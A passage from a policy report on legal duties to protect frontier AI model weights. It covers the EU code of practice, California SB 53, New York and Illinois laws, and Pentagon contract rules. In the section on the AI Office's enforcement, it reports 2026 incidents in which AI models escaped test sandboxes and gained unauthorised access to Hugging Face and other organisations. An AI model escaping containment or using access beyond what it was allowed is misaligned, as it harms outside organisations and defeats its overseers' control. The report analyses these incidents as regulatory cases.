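A signatory must consider its models' current and expected capabilities when it sets its security goal. Its safety framework must also describe the security measures the signatory would need at each tier of risk, and estimate when its models will reach the next tier. The signatory can introduce these measures in stages as its models become more capable, which is sensible because an early training run may produce nothing worth stealing. However, the code does not specify a capability at which the goal must cover a stronger attacker, so two companies with equally dangerous models could choose different goals.

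The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The Diffusion Rule had a similar exemption based on training computation. Capability is a better measure of what a thief would gain, but it is harder to compare. A model may be worse than a downloadable one at most tasks but better at designing viruses, and the commitment includes no method for ranking such a model. For every other model, the commitment applies until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

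### The listed measures and their substitutes

An appendix sets out what signatories should do to meet the goal. For unreleased weights, they should:

- keep a register of every device and location that holds a copy;
- encrypt stored weights, and decrypt them only for legitimate use in temporary memory;
- let only necessary people and software reach the weights, and check these permissions at least every six months;
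- limit how fast data can leave through interfaces that reach the weights;
- do background checks on staff who could get access;
- isolate running models in "sandboxes", so that they cannot easily reach other systems.

The appendix also includes, "as appropriate", confidential computing, which RAND expects only at SL4. Its more routine measures include software updates, email filtering and round-the-clock detection tools.

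Most measures consist of an objective and a means of achieving it. One measure, for example, is to store encryption keys on a particular kind of security chip to prevent unauthorised access to the weights. A company that designs its own hardware could store the keys differently, as long as its method achieved the same objective. It would have to justify the substitute in its Model Report, which signatories send to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

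This is a good compromise between a checklist and a free choice of defences. The testing requirements are weaker. The code calls for independent outside reviews "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the company initially makes this judgement itself. Signatories should also hold frequent mock attacks "as appropriate", but their own staff can carry them out. Frontier developers have much better security teams than the US contractors and hospitals that once assessed themselves, but these teams have the same conflict of interest.

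A signatory that discovers that its model weights have been stolen must send the AI Office an initial report within five days, whereas SB 1047 would have set a three-day reporting deadline.

### What changed after the third draft

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published four months before the final code, would have required signatories to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". Signatories that reasonably foresaw attackers of the SL4 class would also have had to research and implement defences in line with at least SL4.

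| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard | SL3 or equivalent | A Security Goal that covers the three groups of attackers |
| State attackers | SL4 if the company reasonably foresees attackers of that class | Only as "other expected threat actors" |
| What companies must protect | Unreleased weights, plus algorithmic insights, training data and training code | Models and their physical infrastructure |
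| Listed measures | Illustrative examples | Required, unless a substitute achieves the same objective |
| Models weaker than an open one | Covered | Exempt |

The final code kept much of the substance of SL3, although it appears to abandon it. The attackers that every goal must cover are essentially those in RAND's SL3 class, and the listed measures became more binding. The third draft had treated these measures as examples because companies complained that the second draft was too prescriptive. The final code cites RAND's report only as an example of guidance that a company may compare its defences with in the Model Report.

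The loss of the SL4 clause matters more. The draft required particular defences once a company foresaw a particular class of attacker, while the final text requires only that the company include attackers it expects. Under the draft, a company could have disputed whether it foresaw an SL4 attack, but not which standard would then apply. According to one of the draft's examples, SL4 defences did not yet exist, so the clause could have caused difficulties for any developer that admitted it was a target for foreign spies.

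The final code also no longer explicitly protects know-how. Someone who steals a developer's training code and best algorithmic ideas may be able to build a similar model without stealing the weights. Signatories might still protect this material as part of their general cybersecurity, but the code's most specific measures cover only weights.

The chairs did not explain why they removed the references to SL3 and SL4. Their statement mentions "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints only in general terms. The whole chapter also became shorter, with ten commitments instead of the 16 that the European Commission listed for the third draft.

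### Are state attackers covered?

The code does not expressly require defence against foreign intelligence services. The term "non-state external threats" excludes them by definition. An intelligence service that planted an employee could count as an insider threat, but one that broke in over the internet would fall under "other expected threat actors", if the code covers it at all.

That phrase may still have a large effect. The code's glossary treats any list that follows the word "including" as a minimum, so a company that expects attacks by states must include states in its goal. Leading developers would find it hard to claim that they don't expect such attacks. Anthropic, for example, reports publicly on state-sponsored groups that misuse its models, and has recommended SL4 for the whole industry once models become dangerous enough.

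But including states in the goal does not settle how strong an attack the company must withstand. A company might promise to stop mass phishing by a state-sponsored group but not a long operation aimed specifically at its weights. It could also argue that a leading state would gain little from the theft, because the state can already make weapons or carry out cyberattacks without the model. That argument is reasonable for a model that helps amateurs, but poor for one that could speed up a state's own AI research.

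The AI Office could make the duty much clearer without a new law by issuing guidance that every frontier developer should expect attacks from leading states, and by describing the resources those attackers would have. The code's chairs asked the Office to provide this kind of continuing guidance and to review the code fully about every two years.

### What signatories have said about their goals

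A signatory must give the AI Office its framework and its Model Report, which contains the Security Goal. It has to publish only summaries of these, and only where they are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can remove sensitive details. The published frameworks give some idea of companies' thinking, but may differ from the goals the companies have sent to the Office.

When the code came out, Anthropic's policy was unusually explicit about which attackers it covered. Its standard for the models it then considered most dangerous was meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state programmes that used broad, untargeted methods. It excluded states that specifically targeted Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with comparable resources, and sophisticated insiders. The last exclusion fits badly with the code, whose definition of insiders includes senior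 managers and researchers. Anthropic's 2026 roadmap refers only to "most attackers", which gives the public less to hold the company to.

Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 recommended SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. It planned only SL2 for models that could help cause mass casualties. A Security Goal set at SL2 would fall below the code's minimum, which is defence against a team with up to €1 million to spend. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 listed security practices but did not commit to stopping a particular class of attacker.

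The third draft would have made these frameworks easier to compare. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote a template framework based on that draft, with "at least RAND SL3" as a security requirement. Under the final code, an outsider has to work out whether "most attackers" is stricter than SL2.

### Signing and not signing

By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic had committed to signing the code, while Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

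A company that does not sign the code still has the duty in Article 55. It can use other appropriate methods to show that it complies, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. But it has to persuade the Commission that those methods are adequate, and the Commission has indicated that it may send such companies more requests for information. In principle Meta could choose a weaker standard than SL3, but the code gives the Commission an obvious benchmark for judging that choice.

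Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance with the Act until the EU adopts a formal technical standard. To fine a company, the Commission would have to show that it broke the Act. Missing the company's Security Goal would not be enough, because the code is not a contract, but a company that fell well short of its own goal would have trouble arguing that its protection was "adequate". The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

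This gives companies a reason to write modest or vague goals, which are easier to meet, because an ambitious goal could later be used as evidence against them. The code's minimum reduces this problem for goals about criminals and insiders, but does little for goals about state attackers, which companies have the most freedom to set.

### The AI Office's powers

Article 55 has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Its enforcement powers took effect on schedule, even though the Commission had proposed in late 2025 to postpone other parts of the Act. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. This transition period mostly applies to older models, which are less attractive to thieves.

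The Act gives the powers to the Commission, which acts mainly through the AI Office. Each power has a limit when applied to the security of model weights.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Limit for weight security |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Request documents and answers | The evidence is the company's own account |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Request access to a model, including source code, and appoint outside experts to test it | Testing a model reveals little about the defences of the servers that hold it |
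| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Require steps to reduce risk; restrict, withdraw or recall a model | An order to reduce risk requires an evaluation that raises serious concern |
| Fines (Article 101) | Fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission must show intent or negligence |

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The Commission can fine a company before any theft occurs, because weak security can violate Article 55. SB 1047, by contrast, would have allowed fines on developers only after harm or an imminent threat. The Commission can also fine a company that gives it misleading information or refuses access to a model.

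If a model were withdrawn from Europe, the developer would lose customers, but the weights would be no safer, because the developer would still have them and a thief could still take them. The threat of withdrawal is useful mainly as pressure to improve the defences.

If a company in talks with the Commission offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, Article 93 also lets the Commission make them legally binding. This could give a Security Goal much more force. A developer could, for instance, promise to withstand an SL4 attacker by a certain date and accept an independent mock attack. A breach of that promise would be much easier to prove than inadequate protection.

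The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of its evaluation unit at 36. The chairs of the security chapter had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit and 200 for the whole team implementing the Act. They pointed to the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which has no regulation to enforce but hired leading experts by paying more than usual and recruiting faster. A staff of 36 could study 15 companies' reports quite closely, but most would need to be security specialists to judge whether a data centre could stop a well-funded attacker.

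### Can the Office inspect a site outside the EU?

EU officials probably could not search an American data centre without permission. Article 92 lets the Commission request access to a model through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools", but does not mention entering buildings. Even if it did, officials would need the consent of the United States, because a government cannot normally enforce its laws on another country's territory.

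There may be an exception inside the EU. When a company builds a product such as a chatbot on its own model, the 2024 text of the Act gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over that product, which include entering business premises and making unannounced inspections. But these powers exist to check whether the product complies, and a company could challenge their use to test the security of the underlying weights. They would also help little if all copies of the weights were in the United States.

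The Office can ask for other evidence, such as network designs, access logs and the results of outside reviews. It could also make a site visit part of a binding commitment, since a company that faces a fine or a ban on its model may prefer to let inspectors in. The European Commission's *Call for participants* shows that the Office has sought expert advice on "embedded evaluations" of systemic-risk models. If "embedded" means that evaluators work inside a company, they would be closer to the systems that hold the weights, though their job would be to test models.

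American secrecy rules may also restrict what the Office sees. The code lets signatories remove material from a Model Report if national security law requires it. If US intelligence agencies helped a developer build defences against foreign states, the developer might have to leave out its description of those defences, which the Office most needs to read.

### How the Office has used its powers

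The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told reporters that the Commission had asked about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

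The requests followed incidents that summer in which AI agents attacked outside organisations. During cybersecurity tests in July, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Office sent the two companies the requests after it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

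By early December the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Faisal (2026), citing Bloomberg in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, wrote that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month, but that the decision might be delayed until January.

In these cases, models got out of a test environment, and nobody has reported a theft of weights. The cases are still relevant to the security commitment because the code lists sandboxes among its measures and treats a model as a possible insider. A finding that a company's sandboxes were inadequate would be the first official indication of how strictly the Commission reads Article 55.

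The cases could also decide how far the Act reaches inside a company. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers dispute its reach. The Act's duties fall on companies that place a model on the European market. Signatories to the code agree to protect a model throughout its life, including during development, and the code treats the version without safeguards as part of the same model. But a company could argue that the Act does not cover a separate model it has never released. If that argument succeeded, Article 55 would not require companies to protect some of the weights that attackers would most want to steal.

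## State laws that make developers publish and follow a security plan, 2025 and 2026

California's Senate Bill 53 avoids much of this uncertainty about unreleased models because it covers a company once it has started to train a frontier model. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. All three require a large developer to publish a plan that covers, among other things, how it protects its model weights, but none sets a security standard. The state can penalise a company for not following its plan.

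### How a published plan becomes a duty

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). If the law required only disclosure, a developer could admit that it did little to protect its weights and then carry on as before. Under SB 53, a developer whose framework promises that two people must approve every transfer of weights breaks the law if it lets one engineer copy the weights without a second person's approval, even if nobody steals anything.

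A company that broke its 2023 commitments to the White House risked at most a consumer-protection case. Under California's law, the attorney general needs to show only that a company did not follow its own framework.

A framework under SB 53 does not need approval, unlike a nuclear plant's security plan. A developer can weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

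### What California requires

"Large frontier developers" must have a framework. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue could therefore train a frontier model without having to write a framework.

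The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including cybersecurity to protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". "Unreleased" most naturally means that the developer has not published the weights, so the clause should cover models that customers can use only through the company's servers, as well as models that only its staff can use. The developer has to address insiders, but does not have to say how skilled or well funded an attacker its defences can stop.

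Another of the ten subjects is how the developer incorporates national and international standards and accepted best practice. If a federal agency published a standard for protecting weights, developers would have to explain their approach to it, but they could say they had decided not to adopt it.

#### Redactions

SB 53 lets a developer remove material from its published framework to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Some secrecy is necessary because a detailed account of the defences would help a thief. But the developer does not have to send the full version to the state. To get it, the attorney general would probably have to open an investigation, which would require some reason to suspect a problem.

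That reason might come from an employee. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against staff who manage the risk of serious incidents if they tell the attorney general that the company has broken the law. A security engineer who knows that the company has not put a promised control in place would probably qualify. This may be California's most realistic way to learn about weak protection before a theft.

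#### Stolen weights and incident reports

California's law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Theft of model weights, or unauthorised access to them, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If an intelligence service copied a model and used it secretly for research, nobody would be injured, so the developer would not have to report the theft to the state.

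There is also a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it helps little because it applies only to incidents that already qualify as critical safety incidents. Harm from a catastrophe, such as an autonomous cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion in damage, also qualifies, but by then the state has lost the chance to prepare. The EU's code of practice, by contrast, requires signatories to report any theft of weights within five days.

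#### Penalties

The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Violations include failing to publish a proper framework, failing to follow it, and making a materially false or misleading statement about it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The state can sue without waiting for harm or an imminent threat to public safety, whereas SB 1047 would have required one or the other before the state could fine a developer.

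For a company with revenue of exactly $500 million, the maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with an EU maximum of at least 3%. SB 53 does not explain how to count violations, so a control missing for 100 days might be one violation or many. It also does not expressly let a court order the developer to improve its defences. The attorney general could seek such an order under the state's general law against unfair business practices, since SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place.

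### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. She complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, is much closer to California's law. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that legislators had also dropped a requirement for outside audits after months of negotiation in which industry had a lot of influence.

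Illinois kept its audit requirement and, on 6 July 2026, became the first state to require audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). All three laws use the same computation and revenue thresholds and nearly identical wording on model weights.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: AI Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|
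| Security duty | Publish and follow a framework that describes the approach to protecting unreleased weights | The same, but the framework must go into detail | The same as California |
| Verifier | None required | None required, but a new state office can make rules | An independent auditor, every year |
| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
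| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a critical incident, so their shorter deadlines still don't apply to a theft that injures nobody.

#### New York's new office

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which already enforces cybersecurity rules for banks. The office may make rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements, including that developers send it their frameworks.

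This power could matter a great deal for weight security. The law requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer protects its weights, and the office could decide that a description is detailed only if it identifies the attackers the defences should stop. Developers would then have to publish at least an outline of something like the EU's Security Goal. The office would find it harder to justify requiring every developer to reach SL3, because its powers mainly concern information.

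From 2027, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement covers only the company's identity, addresses, main owners and contacts. The office that receives it cannot reject it because the company's security is poor. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. Illinois has a similar requirement. A legislature that later wanted to license developers could start by adding a security condition to these statements.

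#### Illinois's auditors

The auditor in Illinois checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including by following the developer's own framework, and assesses the developer's internal controls. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all reasonably necessary material, without redactions. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

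These rules are good, but they suit checking documents better than testing defences. The auditor does not have to attempt a mock attack or judge whether the framework is strong enough. The law requires experience with experts in frontier model safety but does not mention cybersecurity, which is a different skill. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and can insist that the auditor read sensitive papers at the developer's premises without taking notes. This restriction sensibly protects against spies, but applying it strictly could make a thorough audit difficult.

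The state sees less than the auditor because the developer can redact the audit report before giving it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer also publishes a redacted copy and a summary. If the report found a serious weakness in how the company stores its weights, the company could argue that it had to redact that passage to protect its cybersecurity.

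California is preparing for audits but does not yet require them. Newsom signed bills on independent audits in 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). The state will certify AI auditors and must have a full registry running by 1 January 2029 (de Boer, *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*).

### A plan to stop criminals but not states

A developer might promise in its framework to protect unreleased weights against criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but openly exclude foreign intelligence services. Anthropic's 2025 policy made a similar exception for states. How the laws applied to such a developer would depend on what happened next.

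If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights, the developer would probably have broken none of the three laws, because its plan said it would not stop such an attacker. It would have to report the theft only if someone was hurt. An Illinois auditor could correctly have found the company in full compliance a month earlier. New York's office could have required a fuller explanation of why the plan excluded state attackers, which might have embarrassed the company into doing more.

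If a criminal gang stole the weights, whether the company had broken its promise would depend on the wording. "We will prevent theft by criminal groups" would be false, but "We design our defences to resist criminal groups" might still be true, and the attorney general would have to prove that the design was inadequate. Proving that the company had promised to encrypt every copy and left one unencrypted would be far easier. A promise to use particular controls is therefore easier to enforce than a promise to stop a class of attacker, even though a promise to stop attackers gives more information about how safe the weights are.

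Suppose instead that nobody attacks, but the developer stops vetting contractors to hire faster, although its framework says it vets them all. This breaks all three laws. California and New York might never find out unless an employee told them, and New York's act has no whistleblower section. In Illinois, the auditor should discover it within about a year. Once all the Illinois duties apply, the three states together could fine the company up to $3 million for a first violation and $7 million for a repeat, assuming each counted one violation.

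A developer that has promised to stop criminal gangs might later decide that doing so is too expensive and promise to stop only amateurs. All three states would allow this if the developer published the change and gave a reason. The attorneys general could then enforce only the new promise.

### Should the laws set a minimum?

The last case raises the main objection to relying on SB 53 for security. A company takes on more legal risk when it makes more demanding promises, so the law may bind careful developers more tightly than careless ones.

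Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the law omits SB 1047's protections before training, annual audits and fines tied to the cost of computing. SB 53 also omits the earlier bill's clause on "advanced persistent threats", which was the only description of an attacker.

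California officials can't add a security minimum by regulation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. None of these definitions concerns security, and only the legislature can change them. SB 53 wouldn't require a developer to improve its plan if criminals became capable of attacks that only national governments could carry out before. The developer must review the plan every year, but has to update it only "as appropriate".

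*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would have developers publish frameworks that meet federal standards and undergo government examination. This would keep SB 53's useful requirement that developers follow their plans, but the federal government would set the standard instead of the company.

Supporters of the California approach reply that legislators don't yet know enough to write the standard. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2025), which Newsom had requested, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a guide to carrying out such laws, warn that regulating too early may entrench bad policies, while waiting too long leaves the public exposed. They say SB 53 lets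 companies design their own precautions and produces evidence for better laws later. They call it a first step and say California still needs to strengthen outside assessment. One contributor to the guide has since joined Anthropic and another now works for the state office that receives incident reports, so both know the subject well but have a stake in it.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The institute is a conservative think tank that does not usually favor new regulation. R Street, a free-market group, disagrees and lists the RAISE Act among the ten worst kinds of state AI policy.

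Uncertainty about what works is a strong argument against requiring specific protections for model weights at SL4 and above, where RAND's experts disagreed. The argument is weak at SL1 and SL2, because a legislature could require those measures now without settling any difficult question. A legislature could also require each developer to name the attackers it expects to stop, without prescribing any technology.

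Transparency also works best when the people who read a disclosure can act on it and have a reason to. A customer who learns that a chatbot makes mistakes can switch to another, but loses little if a spy copies the model and may not care. Legislators, insurers, investors and large business customers are the most likely to act on a weak security plan, but redactions may keep them from telling a weak plan from a strong one.

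### Enforcement so far

Of the three laws, only SB 53 was in force in 2026. As of early December, California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a case under it.

SB 53's definitions were too narrow to cover the July attack in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, called that a mistake. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model is a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and the same condition applies to stolen weights. A simple repair would be to amend both clauses to cover events that create a serious risk, even if no one is hurt.

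From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce annual reports on incidents. These will combine and anonymise the information, so they may show how many incident reports the state received but not which developer had a problem.

### Challenges in court and from Washington

A developer challenging these laws would probably argue that they violate the First Amendment by compelling speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court held in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. The court was concerned that the state was forcing companies to take positions on controversial subjects. A description of who can open a file of model weights is much more like the plain factual disclosures that courts usually let states require. Even if a court struck down the duty to publish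 a security plan, the state could argue that the duty to follow one regulates conduct and should survive.

A 2023 Supreme Court decision made it harder for opponents to argue that one state may not regulate a national industry. The Court upheld a California rule on pork that mainly affected farms in other states. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their models in all three states and the duties are largely the same. This weakens the complaint that companies face conflicting state rules, though the audits and deadlines differ. Michigan and Massachusetts have considered similar bills, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

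President Trump signed an order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. According to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the order directs federal agencies to challenge laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". It created a Justice Department task force to sue states and required the Commerce Department to list burdensome laws. It singled out, among others, laws that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, which suggests the administration had laws like SB 53 in mind.

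The order does not cancel any state law, because that would take a court victory or an act of Congress. *AI Regulation Tracker* (Intelligibberish, 2026), an anonymous website, reported in April that the task force had not sued. In March the White House published the policies it wanted Congress to adopt in place of state rules, after two attempts to override those rules had failed in Congress (Hayden, 2026, *Patchwork or Consensus?*). A 2026 federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would override the main duties in all three state laws, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

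SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. A federal agency buying AI for secret work could therefore forbid the developer to publish parts of its security plan. The agency could also use the contract to require much stronger protection than California does.

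## Government contracts as a source of security duties, 2025 and 2026

A federal agency that buys AI can demand security measures that Congress has never required of the industry, because a company that dislikes the terms can decline to sell. Agencies do this mainly through standard clauses, which the Federal Acquisition Regulation supplies for the whole government and the Pentagon adds to in its own supplement. A supplier that breaks a clause can lose payment, the contract and later work.

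An agency can also make certification a condition of award, so a company must show that it meets a standard before it gets the contract. This is a little like a licence, but a company that fails loses only the sale and can keep training models. Many security clauses "flow down", meaning the main contractor must impose them on its subcontractors. This matters for AI because an agency may buy a model through a cloud provider or software company and have no contract with the developer.

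### Section 1513 of the defence act

Congress applied this method to AI in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual defense policy law, which took effect on 18 December 2025. Section 1513, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the defense secretary to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI systems that the Pentagon acquires. The secretary must then amend the Pentagon's procurement rules, or take similar action, to require contractors to follow the framework.

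The section covers a system's weights, source code, training data and evaluation software, and details of the methods and algorithms used to develop it. Its scope is broader than that of the EU's final code of practice, which dropped explicit protection for know-how. The duties would apply to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such a system under an agreement with the Pentagon, so they could bind a cloud provider as well as a developer.

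Section 1513 is much vaguer about the attacker. Its strictest tier must give protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", the computer systems that hold classified information or directly support military and intelligence work. That implies defence against foreign spies, but the section never mentions them. One heading refers to "highly capable cyber threat actors", but the text below it describes highly capable AI systems that those actors might want to steal. The Pentagon would have to decide how much skill, money and inside help to assume the attacker has.

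Section 6601 of the same act is clearer about the attacker. It directs the head of the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by nation states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The guidance is not binding, but the Pentagon could use the agency's description of these attackers to define the top tier under section 1513, which would give contractors something close to a design basis threat for model weights.

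The secretary also has to weigh the benefits of security against the slowing of AI development, and tailor the requirements narrowly to what each contractor does. This is reasonable, but a reluctant secretary could use it to justify weak rules.

The only fixed deadline in section 1513 was for a progress update to Congress within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. Neither the framework nor the contractors' duties have a deadline (Crowell & Moring, *CMMC for AI?*). As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published the framework or proposed a rule to enforce it, so no developer yet has a duty under the section. The Pentagon did issue guidance on buying AI in October, but it concerned "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" (Harper (2026), *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A bipartisan Senate bill that month proposed new reporting duties for large AI contractors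 but only voluntary guidance (Vincent (2026), *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

### The defence certification scheme

Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to build on its existing Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) where feasible. The scheme began with the defence act for fiscal year 2020, and its requirements first appeared in contracts in November 2025. It has three levels, and the official responsible for each contract chooses which applies. Under the final procurement rule in the Federal Register, subcontractors must also submit their self-assessments and confirm that they continue to comply.

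| Level | What it protects | Security requirements | Assessor under the original plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public information about a federal contract | 15 | The company |
| 2 | Sensitive but unclassified government information | 110 | The company or an accredited private assessor |
| 3 | The most sensitive of that unclassified information | The same 110, plus 24 more | A Pentagon assessment centre |

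CMMC Level 3 is meant to protect against advanced persistent threats. eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) defines these much as California's SB 1047 did, but adds that the attackers keep trying over a long period and adapt to the defences. The definition does not specify how many staff or how much money the attackers have. A company passes by having the required controls in place, and does not have to show that such an attacker would fail. JD Supra's *CMMC Level 3* pointed out that the proposed rule did not specify which information was sensitive enough to require Level 3, so it was unclear who would need it.

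No new contract can currently require Level 3. On 13 July 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now also calls itself, suspended the scheme's second phase four months before it was due to begin. That phase would have made outside certification a normal condition of award for many contracts. According to Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a log kept by a compliance company, officials were told to accept only self-assessments and to remove requirements for private or government assessors from open tenders and, when the chance arose, from existing contracts.

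The department said that certification cost too much, citing estimates of $593,800 for certification by an outside assessor and $388,600 for a self-assessment. There were also only about 100 approved assessors for more than 120,000 small businesses. Neither problem is serious for frontier developers, because there are few of them and the extra $205,200 for an outside assessor is trivial next to the cost of training a frontier model.

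The suspension returns the Pentagon to self-assessment, which audits in 2019 had already shown to be unreliable. GovCIO Media & Research's *Where the Pentagon’s CMMC Overhaul Could Go Next* quotes a critic who says government assessors have found contractors' true scores to be 100 to 150 points below what they reported, on a scale that runs from -203 to 110. Matthew Travis wrote in *The Cyber AB’s Response* that there is "absolutely no substitute for third-party verification", though he has a stake in the outcome because he heads the body that accredits the private assessors.

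Even the complaints about cost do not clearly support the suspension. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, which summarises press reports on almost 1,000 responses to the department's request for comments, says companies often complained about the cost of the security itself, such as software and documentation. Suspending outside assessments does not remove those costs. In October a Pentagon task force outlined several changes, including a possible narrower restart of the second phase, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The department had not approved any of them by the end of that month.

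A narrower restart could suit AI well. The Pentagon could exempt small suppliers while sending its own assessors to the few companies that train frontier models. It still carries out some government-led assessments, so it would not have to build the capacity from nothing.

### Civilian contract clauses and cloud authorisation

On 6 March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the civilian government, published a draft AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft would have overridden any conflicting terms in a seller's own commercial contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). Industry objected strongly, and GSA released a revised version on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists several concessions, such as protection for trade secrets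 and a chance for sellers to fix a breach before GSA ends a contract for cause.

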